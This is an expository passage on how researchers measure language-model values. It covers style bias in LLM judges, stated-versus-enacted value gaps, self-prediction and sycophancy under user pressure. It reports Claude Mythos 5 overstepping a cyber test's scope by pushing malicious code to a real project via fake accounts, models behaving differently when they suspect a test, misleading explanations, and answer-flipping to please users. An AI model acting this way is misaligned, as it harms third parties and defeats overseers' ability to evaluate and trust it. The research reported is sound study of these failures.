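LLM judges may give style even more weight. Of the six judges in *EVALUESTEER*, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured longer responses. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the judges chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain text with text that used headings and bullet points. Human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the humans did. The human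 figure comes from only two people judging 30 pairs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Researchers can reduce the problem by limiting length. PRISM asked models for at most 50 words, and PLURAL's human test set a limit of 100. They can also compare countries instead of looking at one win rate alone. Suppose A's advantage in country $c$ is the sum of a style effect $s$ that is the same everywhere and a value effect $v_c$:

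$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = s + v_c$$

Subtracting one country's log-odds from the other's removes $s$. In the pooling example, A's win rates of 80% and 30% give log-odds of 1.39 and −0.85, a difference of 2.23. If A had been less polished, lowering $s$ by 1, the win rates would have been 60% and 14%, but the difference would still be 2.23. The difference is therefore better evidence about values than either win rate.

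The subtraction fails if people in X like long or warm responses more than people in Y do. To test for this, researchers need responses that vary style and values separately, as *EVALUESTEER* does for LLM judges. They could write each stance in a short and a long version, show all four combinations in both countries, and measure how much of the difference between countries remains when both responses have the same style.

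## Comparing what the model says it values with what it does

Researchers can learn which responses people prefer by asking them to choose, and which values a model states by giving it a questionnaire, but neither method shows whether a model that endorses honesty will give honest advice. To test this, researchers ask the model to state a value or an intention, separately give it a concrete case where that value bears on the choice, and score how well its response matches what it stated. The case can be a choice between two written actions, a user's request for advice, or a task such as rating cover letters, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

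Economists call what someone says they value a stated preference and what they choose a revealed preference. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) recommend asking each question in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer often adjusts its later answer to be consistent with it.

### Scoring the agreement

Let $v_k$ be a model's stated support for value $k$, from 0 to 1, and $a_k$ the share of concrete cases in which it acts on that value. The agreement rate is the share of values for which $v_k$ and $a_k$ fall on the same side of 0.5. The distance, for $K$ values, is

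$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |v_k - a_k|$$

Researchers also report the correlation between the two sets of numbers, which shows whether the values a model rates highly are the ones it acts on most. The table gives an invented model's results for ten values.

| Values | Stated support | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and six others | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wealth, power | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.9 | 0.1 |

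The agreement rate is 90%, the distance is only 0.08 and the correlation is 0.71. Yet the model's statements strongly support privacy, and it acts against privacy nine times out of ten. Someone who wanted to use it for medical records would need the last row rather than the averages. The correlation can also miss a consistent gap between statements and actions, since it would be 1 if the model acted on every value exactly half as often as its statements suggested.

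### Fifty-six values in twelve countries

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* applied this design to 56 values from Schwartz's theory, including loyalty, wealth and social power. It crossed them with 12 countries and 11 areas of life, such as health and politics, which gave 7,392 cases. In one task, seven models rated their agreement with each value. In the other, they chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. Both tasks' prompts began by telling the model to suppose it was from a particular country. For health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power, meaning control over others, but chose the action that expressed it.

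The study's "alignment rate" is an F1 score, not the share of cases that match. It treats "disagree" as the answer to detect. If a model rejects a value in both tasks in $b$ cases, and its two answers conflict in $m$ cases, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + m}$$

Cases where the model supports the value both times do not count toward the score. Suppose 85 of 100 cases match. If 20 of those matches are rejections, the score is 40/55, or 0.73. If only five are rejections, the score is 10/25, or 0.40, even though the model contradicts itself in 15 cases either way.

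This explains why the published scores look low. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.564 across topics and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.179, but the models' statements and actions conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases. The ranking also depends on which score is used, since GPT-4o-mini had the best F1 score but came fourth of the seven models on raw agreement, behind GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The F1 scores for five of the countries are below.

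| Model | United States | France | India | Philippines | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

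Most of the models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for Western ones, though Gemma and GPT-3.5-turbo showed little of this difference. Part of the difference could come from how F1 is calculated, since a model that rejects fewer values when it answers as a Ugandan will get a lower F1 score for the same number of conflicts.

The quality of the actions is another problem. A language model wrote them, and annotators from nine of the countries checked ten each. They judged that 88% of the actions accurately expressed the intended stance, with 100% for Germany and the United States but 70% for Egypt. If about one action in eight does not express the intended stance, a conflict rate of 14% to 19% may largely result from bad items. The model also played a national role in both tasks, so the study measures whether two impersonations agree rather than whether a model acts on its own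 values.

### Whether people do any better

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same test. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts describing dilemmas about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten basic values, which the researchers arranged into 15,000 four-option questions. In one post, a separated parent objects to the father's plan to introduce their three-year-old to his new girlfriend. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed.

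Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered these questions and a standard questionnaire of 40 portraits. For every pair of models, the correlation between how often they chose each value was 0.99 or 1.00. Their overall priorities were therefore almost identical, but two models could favour security equally often and still do so in different dilemmas.

The models' questionnaire results predicted those priorities poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32. For 47 Americans who took the questionnaire and answered about a hundred of the dilemmas, the average was 0.41. Each correlation covers only ten values, so a single correlation of 0.41 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.8. The study is therefore weak evidence that models are less consistent than people.

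Psychologists have long known that people's answers to questionnaires predict their conduct poorly. Given the human figure, it is hard to argue that models are unusually inconsistent, or that a low correlation reveals a fault peculiar to their training. But with a correlation of 0.32, a questionnaire is still little help to a developer who wants to know what a model will advise.

The human and model correlations may also have different causes. When the researchers repeated a dilemma with the options in another order, people gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. The models' choices varied little when the researchers reworded the prompts. If random variation lowered the human correlation, then the true correlation between people's values and choices is higher than 0.41, and the true difference between people and models is larger than the measured one.

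On the dilemmas, average human priorities correlated with the models' at 0.99, although individual people differed greatly. This could mean that the models have absorbed average human values, or that some of the actions are better advice. A meeting to clarify an agreement will probably appeal to many people who don't share the value it was meant to express, and such options would shift everyone's choices in the same direction regardless of their questionnaire answers.

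Huang and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that models can't tell which action expresses which value. Given a value and asked to pick the matching action, four of the models were right 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell by as much as 6.6 percentage points (for Gemini 2.5 Pro) when the prompt instead told them to answer as a person who strongly held the value.

### How the questions change the gap

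The concrete case has to test the same thing as the general statement, and this is difficult to arrange. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness and similar matters, each with a set of concrete cases. They defined the deviation as

$$D = |P(A \mid \text{context}) - P(A)|$$

where $P(A)$ is how often a model chose principle $A$ across ten wordings of the general question, and $P(A \mid \text{context})$ is how often it chose the matching option in the cases. A model that endorses a principle in nine wordings out of ten but follows it in half the cases has a deviation of 0.4. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. As in the invented example, the averages conceal a good deal, because GPT-4.1's deviations ranged from 0.061 on one moral question to a complete reversal, 1.000, on one about risk.

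Some of these deviations are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but would not have a self-driving car hit two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count that as a deviation, even though the general question was only about sacrificing one. They also asked whether people put attractiveness before money when choosing partners. GPT-4.1 answered yes, then chose the more attractive partner when playing a man called Peter and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. The yes answer was about people in general, so it does not contradict choosing the richer partner as Kate.

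That case is more useful as evidence about the model's explanations. Only the gender of the character and the candidates had changed, but GPT-4.1 justified its choice for Kate on grounds of compatibility and never mentioned gender. Researchers asking the model for its reasons would have received a plausible answer omitting the factor that changed the result.

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, even though they had told it to choose. Mahajan and colleagues' *Mind the Gap* found that a neutral option could raise the agreement between stated and revealed preferences or eliminate it, depending on which questions offered it. The measured gap therefore depends partly on the answer options, so two studies may report different gaps for equally consistent models.

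Whether more capable models look more consistent also depends on which answer options are allowed. When neutral answers were allowed only for the abstract values, capability and agreement correlated at 0.58 across 16 models. The correlation was −0.2 and not significant when both parts forced a choice.

Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This might close a gap between stated values and choices if the gap arose because models weren't applying their stated priorities. Agreement between the rankings and the choices improved modestly for a few small models and fell for many others, including all the Claude models.

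### From choosing an action to writing advice

Because chatbot users rarely provide a list of actions to choose from, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared stated values with advice that models wrote freely. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, a model stated whether its advice to the user facing it should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten Schwartz values. It then wrote the advice in a separate task, and LLM judges identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. Asking about the particular user avoids one weakness of general questionnaires, because a model may reasonably value ambition in general but not encourage it in an exhausted user.

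The researchers also had the models write advice after reasoning through four steps. The table gives an F1 score averaged over the three possible answers, for about 500 of the dilemmas.

| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

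Reasoning lowered agreement in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and excitement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while it was more likely to keep security. Mentioning a value in the reasoning is therefore not good evidence that the value will affect the answer.

The low scores exaggerate the conflict, though, because Rakshit and colleagues count a value as neutral if the advice never mentions it. If a model says that six values deserve encouragement and then writes a short reply that expresses three, its score drops for the other three even though it acted against none of them. On a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a reversal on every value, GPT-4o scored 0.169 without reasoning and 0.179 with it, which suggests few reversals. The judges' agreement with human labels was also only moderate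 to good (a kappa of about 0.62).

### An audit of personal advice

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (April 2026) compares models' advice with survey answers from the user's country instead of with the models' own statements. It therefore does not measure a value-action gap, but it does examine how models respond to requests that people might really make. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to quit her job. In another, the user's family is already planning a wedding to someone the user feels nothing for.

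The American version was in English and named no country. For nine other countries, the models received each dilemma in the local language, with and without the sentence "I am from [country]", and in English with that sentence. Two LLM judges scored each of the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study compared the scores with rescaled answers to World Values Survey questions.

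On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was widest for the woman's career (1.85) and the arranged marriage (1.78). The exception was a dilemma about challenging a manager's bad decision, where the advice was 0.26 points less individualist. A model may advise users to follow their own wishes at home but to be careful at work, so a single label such as "individualist" does not describe its conduct well.

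The gaps for individual countries are much less reliable because of how the study rescaled the survey. It puts Nigeria at exactly 1.00 on attitudes to divorce and Japan at exactly 5.00. The study explains such values as national averages at the end of the answer scale, but a country could only have such an average if every respondent there gave the same extreme answer. The rescaling more likely stretched the differences between countries. Averaging the study's scores for the advice itself, before comparing them with the survey, gives different results.

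| User's country | Advice | Rescaled survey answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |

Nigerians and Japanese received similar advice, so most of the difference between their gaps comes from their survey results. The study attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes of Japan as a group-oriented society. That may be part of the explanation, but a model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice would also look too individualist for Nigeria and not individualist enough for Japan. The models did adapt their advice somewhat, most of all for India.

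The scores may also be unreliable, because the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575 and no people checked them. The prompt told the judges which country the user came from, so their own ideas about Nigerians or Indians could have influenced the scores. The survey questions also match the dilemmas only loosely. For example, the arranged marriage dilemma is compared with attitudes to divorce. The survey doesn't show what advice people want either, since someone who disapproves of divorce may still want a chatbot to take an unhappy marriage seriously.

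### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

Researchers could avoid building so many cases if models could predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine behavioural evaluations, on topics such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules during a task. They measured how often each model misbehaved in different situations, asked it to predict those rates, and correlated the predictions with the measurements. They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlations for 12 model set-ups.

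| What the model was shown | Predicting its own behaviour | Predicting AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Showing them the test questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about themselves. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35, and averaging other models' measured behaviour reached 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models' predictions contain some information about how AI assistants tend to behave, but very little about how each model differs from the others.

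The 0.24 would have looked like modest self-knowledge without the comparison with AI agents in general. Earlier studies on both sides of the question lack a similar comparison, including those in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings.

Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. For example, a model might predict that AI agents would lie in 30% of cases and that it would lie in 15%. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

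Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted their own behaviour about as well as much smaller models did, although the comparison covered only four evaluations and could have missed a modest improvement. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

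Other researchers have argued that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the dispute. One team found that models fine-tuned to predict their own answers did so better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same answers. Another team replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself. These experiments concern answers to single prompts, so a positive result would not show that a model can predict how often it will lie across many situations.

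A model may not act on its own prediction, even when the prediction is correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models' behaviour, notes that models can describe the best strategy for a game in which two players should take turns, or predict an opponent's next move, and still fail to adapt their own play.

### An attack that the model said would do harm

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated a much more serious conflict between words and actions. In July 2026, it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations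 in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Tests on models from other companies produced similar results.

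This comparison is closer than most questionnaires allow, because the question and the action concern the same people and the same attack. It shows that the model could work out that the attack was harmful, but not that it had done so when it attacked, since the direct question may have prompted it to consider the matter for the first time. While attacking, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated.

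### When a model recognises a test

A model's belief that it is in a test can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose a model acts on its stated values in 95% of cases when it suspects a test and in 70% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80% of the researchers' cases, they will measure

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$$

For users, whose requests rarely look like tests, the figure would be closer to 70%. The opposite error is possible when a model believes nobody can be hurt. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, the test would overstate how likely it is to attack people it believes are real.

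Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their case is strong because the model's reasons were invalid and, in the original incident, the belief was false. An agent that can convince itself that real people are simulated may do the same outside a test.

When models can recognize tests, it is also hard to tell whether a newer model has improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI differ on whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the change. If the newer models behaved better because they recognized the tests, they may be no safer in real use.

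Researchers can't tell whether a model suspects a test by reading its written reasoning alone. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined an earlier version, Mythos Preview, with tools that read a model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts, the model suspected a test without writing anything about it. Realistic requests, such as those in the advice audit, are probably harder to recognise as a test than a questionnaire about values. But the audit's ten neatly balanced dilemmas all end with the same question, so they may still look like a test, and the audit did not measure how often the models took them for one.

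## Testing whether stated opinions survive pressure from the user

In most of the tests so far, the user asks a question and accepts the answer. In real conversations, people argue, insist, or mention where they come from and how they vote. Unlike a change of format, this pressure can justify a different answer, because an argument may be good and a user's nationality can affect which advice is useful. Researchers therefore have to measure how often answers change and judge whether the changes were justified. Sycophancy is the usual name for a tendency to agree with users because of who they are or what they think, regardless of the merits.

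### Measuring the effect of an argument

Researchers record the model's stance on each question, then repeat the question unchanged to see how often the stance changes by chance. Next they apply pressure, arguing for one side in some runs and the other side in the rest. They report how often the stance flips and where the answers move.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. Its stance changes on 20 of them (10%) after plain repetition and on 68 (34%) after an argument against its first answer. The argument accounts for the difference of 24 points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 32 points if the two rates are treated as independent. Without the repetition for comparison, a reader would attribute all 68 changes to the argument.

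The way researchers repeat the question affects the baseline. If a model gives one of two answers with probability $p$, its answers in two separate conversations will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 0.9. Since the model under pressure can see its earlier answer and tends to stay consistent with it, the control should include that answer too. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed each conversation with and without one line of pushback, kept everything else identical, and took the difference between the two flip rates. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The baseline can be high even with this control. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pushback.

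A model's first answer may also be unusual for that model. When Huang and Zhang started the conversation from the model's less common answer, a user's opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 33 to 77 percentage points in nine of ten models. Other wordings had much the same effect, so most of these flips were returns to the model's usual answer. A study that collects only one answer per question will count some of these returns as deference to the user.

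### Which way the answers move

To find out whether pressure moves a model towards a country's views, researchers can compare its distance from that country before and after. If $B$ is the answer before, $R$ the answer after, $H_c$ the opinion distribution of country $c$ and $d$ a distance from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{Movement towards } c = d(B, H_c) - d(R, H_c)$$

A positive number means that the model's answer has moved closer. The size of the change, $d(R, B)$, should be reported separately, because an answer can change a great deal without getting closer to anyone's.

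This calculation can mislead when every argument opposes the model's first answer. A model that starts close to American views will then move away from them and towards any country that disagrees with the United States. A fairer test uses questions on which two countries differ, with the model's first answer matching each country on half of them. Suppose the 200 questions are split this way between the United States and Jordan, and the model gives up the American position on 45 of 100 questions and the Jordanian position on 23 of 100. If the repetition rate is 10% in both halves, arguments account for 35 percentage points of the first rate and 13 of the second, which suggests a lean towards Jordan. The lean could still come from better arguments for the Jordanian positions, or from the model being less certain of the American ones.

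### Arguments for and against political claims

*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) tested four models on 62 claims from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each claim. The models responded ten times in each setting, and their answers were scored from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The table gives their average scores when the argument was in the same message as the claim.

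| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Refuting argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

All four models agreed more after a supporting argument than after a refuting one, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. But Llama also agreed more after a refuting argument than after no argument. Averaged over both kinds of argument, its agreement rose 0.63 points from its starting point, and the argument's direction moved it only 0.25 points above or below that average. Most of Llama's increase after a supporting argument therefore came from the presence of an argument, whichever side it took, which a study with only supporting arguments would have missed.

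Kaur also gave the argument after the model had answered. Refuting arguments moved Mistral's answers by an average of 1.43 points when direction is ignored, but its overall average fell by only 0.24. Much of the movement must have cancelled out, and some of it was probably noise. The study's flip measure has a similar weakness because it counts any change of sign, so a shift from −0.1 to 0.1 is a flip but a shift from 2 to 0.5 is not. Kaur reports no flip rate for repetition without an argument, so there is no baseline to subtract.

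Models kept their answers on claims about racial superiority and on the claim that nobody can feel naturally homosexual, but readily changed them on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation. A questionnaire with more claims like those on race and homosexuality would make the same models look steadier.

### Insistence without an argument

Users often disagree without giving reasons. Huang and Zhang tested the effect of such disagreement with 240 short moral stories, comparing users who stated the opposite verdict with users who only disputed the model's. The table shows how many percentage points the flip rate rose after a fairly confident opinion and after a hedged dispute.

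| Model | Opposite opinion | Dispute only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01). A benchmark that tested models only by disputing their answers would rate GPT-5 mini as steady. The effects were also nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers had been split than on those where they had all agreed. Flip rates from two sets of questions are therefore hard to compare unless researchers report how consistent the model's repeated answers were on each set.

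Pressure over several turns has been tested better on facts than on opinions. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced DuET-PD, in which a simulated user tries to change a model's answer over three turns. The multiple-choice questions cover professional knowledge and safety. If the model's first answer is right, the user argues for a wrong one, and if it is wrong, the user argues for the right one. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave up 51% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97% and 99%, so it was almost as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one. The first turn usually had the most effect.

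Most of these flips did not depend on the user giving reasons. Two OpenAI models gave up 32% of their right answers across both sets of questions when the user merely repeated the claim, and 41% when the user cited evidence. Seven smaller open-weight models gave up 76% after repetition and 74% after evidence. These models are old, and the study has no control condition without pressure, so part of each figure may be noise.

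The same comparison is useful for opinions. If a bare "I disagree" changed 25% of the stances in the 200-question example, 15 of the 24 points would come from the user's disagreement and only nine from the content of the argument.

### When the user mentions a country or a party

Few researchers have argued with models over cross-national survey questions. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) comes close, using arguments over several turns in Brazilian Portuguese about Brazilian topics, but it covers only one country. There is slightly more work on how models respond when users mention their nationality without telling the model to answer for a country.

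In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) added "I am from" and a country's name to 101 World Values Survey questions. They covered 13 countries and asked the questions in seven languages. The table compares the answers with those each model gave in English with no country named. The last column shows how much the answers changed when only the language was different.

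| Model | Size of change | Movement towards the country | Movement with language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 | −0.034 |

The answers changed much more than they moved toward those of the user's country. Language alone produced changes of 0.105 to 0.137, so the sentence about nationality added little. The study's 21,008 responses also amount to one per question, country, prompt and model, so nobody can tell how much of the change was random.

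A user's nationality might matter more when their own country is involved in a dispute. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) asked seven open-weight models to analyse invented violations of international law between real countries in conflict or tension. The user was a law student from either the country that had committed the violation or its victim. Between 12% and 33% of the pairs of responses shifted towards the user's country, but 7% to 23% shifted away from it. The net shift was significant only for Qwen3.5-397B, at 12 points. Counting every difference within a pair as deference to the user would therefore have greatly overstated the effect.

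Party labels in the United States have much larger effects. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 Pew questions that most divided the parties. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. The drop for Republican users was much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

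Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume a left-leaning user. When they asked the models which answer the user wanted, without identifying the user, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. This is a problem for every default answer in this literature, because a model may assume a particular user even when the prompt doesn't describe one. Models that started further left also moved further right when the user identified as a conservative Republican (a correlation of 0.80), but this evidence is weaker, because the same pattern would appear if the label brought all six models to a similar end point. The prompt, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", could also be read as a request for a conservative answer.

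A user's identity and stated opinion can have opposite effects on the same model. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models 450 American policy dilemmas, with a profile of the user, a first-person opinion, both or neither. LLM judges scored the responses from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Kimi K2.5's responses to right-leaning and left-leaning profiles differed by 15.8 points, but it moved 5.2 points away from stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's responses to the two kinds of profile differed by 4.6 points, and it moved 10.3 points toward stated opinions. Rankings of the models by profile effect and by opinion effect had a correlation of −0.76. Testing only profiles or only opinions could therefore make a highly sycophantic model look independent.

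### When changing an answer is a fault

On factual questions, researchers can check whether changing an answer improved it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replaces the single flip rate with four, depending on whether the model's first answer and the user's claim are correct. Huang and Zhang found that on arithmetic problems, an opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, mostly because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 17 points, and usually showed no new working.

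Another clue is whether a model gives more weight to better evidence, as a reasonable listener would by trusting an expert more than a beginner. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' false opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and the user's stated expertise changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 points.

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so researchers must compare a model's answers with something else. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes an older test that gives the model a user's political profile and counts how often the model's answer matches the user's view. The test's sample has 159 liberal and 141 conservative users, so a model that always gave the liberal answer would match 53% of them without deferring to anyone.

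Having users take both sides of each topic helps distinguish sycophancy from a model's own opinion. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the model agreed with 100% of users on one side of cats versus dogs and 95% of users on the other, which is sycophancy. On remote work, it agreed with 100% of users on one side and 10% on the other, which looks more like an opinion of its own.

A model may move further in one direction only because the arguments on that side are better. To control for this, researchers can also have people from both sides rate the arguments and keep pairs of similar strength. They can then present each argument alone and both together, in both orders. The table shows invented results for three models on a scale from −2 to 2.

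| Arguments shown | Weighs both | Follows the latest | Never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| For only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Against only | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| For, then against | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Against, then for | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A test with one argument at a time would give the first two models the same flip rate. Adding weak arguments helps interpret the third model's behavior. If a model ignores both strong and weak arguments on a question where informed people disagree, it is probably rigid, though the same firmness is not a fault when the user argues for racial superiority.

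### Training models to respond evenly

Developers can train a model to resist pressure, but it may then reject corrections too. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways and compared the results after three turns of persuasion.

| Training | Gave up right answers (safety) | Accepted corrections (safety) | Gave up right answers (knowledge) | Accepted corrections (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
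| None | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Resist only | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Resist and accept | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

Training on both types of examples worked well for safety questions. On knowledge questions, the model still gave up most of its correct answers, perhaps because it lacked the information needed to tell a good correction from a bad one.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which a model treats similar requests about opposing political sides unequally. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write a similar one on Islam. The paper's benchmark consists of requests for arguments for and against each topic in 50 matched pairs, such as socialism and capitalism. One LLM judge compares the tone of the paired responses, and another scores how helpful each response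 is.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. The tone score was highest for a response midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The training multiplied this score by a helpfulness score, so an evasive response received a low reward even if its tone was balanced.

| Model | Consistency of tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
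| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model's score on a separate test of even-handedness also rose from 82% to 98%. Phan and colleagues' "Helpfulness Consistency" score is less informative about equal treatment than its name suggests, because it averages the scores of single responses. A model that helped only one side would get 50%, the same as one that half-helped both. The topics are mostly American, and a language model wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples that define the midpoint.

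No user in these tests argues with the model or reveals a political view, so the results do not show that the trained model's opinions would survive pressure. Phan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to sycophancy by replacing the left-leaning and right-leaning examples with flattering and contrarian ones, but they have not tested this.

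## Measuring resistance to harmful requests

A model that changes its answer to an opinion question may have a good reason. If a user wants help with fraud, the model should decline however the user words the request, so researchers can score these tests by counting harmful answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial test items on which the model gives the unsafe response:

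$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attacks that succeed}}{\text{attacks tried}}$$

The test items usually come from public sets of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench. Researchers disguise or rephrase each request using one or more attack methods, such as persuasion, fictional scenarios or automated searches for wording that gets the model to comply. They then add a defence, such as extra safety instructions, further training or a filter on the model's output, and repeat the test.

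### Three definitions of defence success

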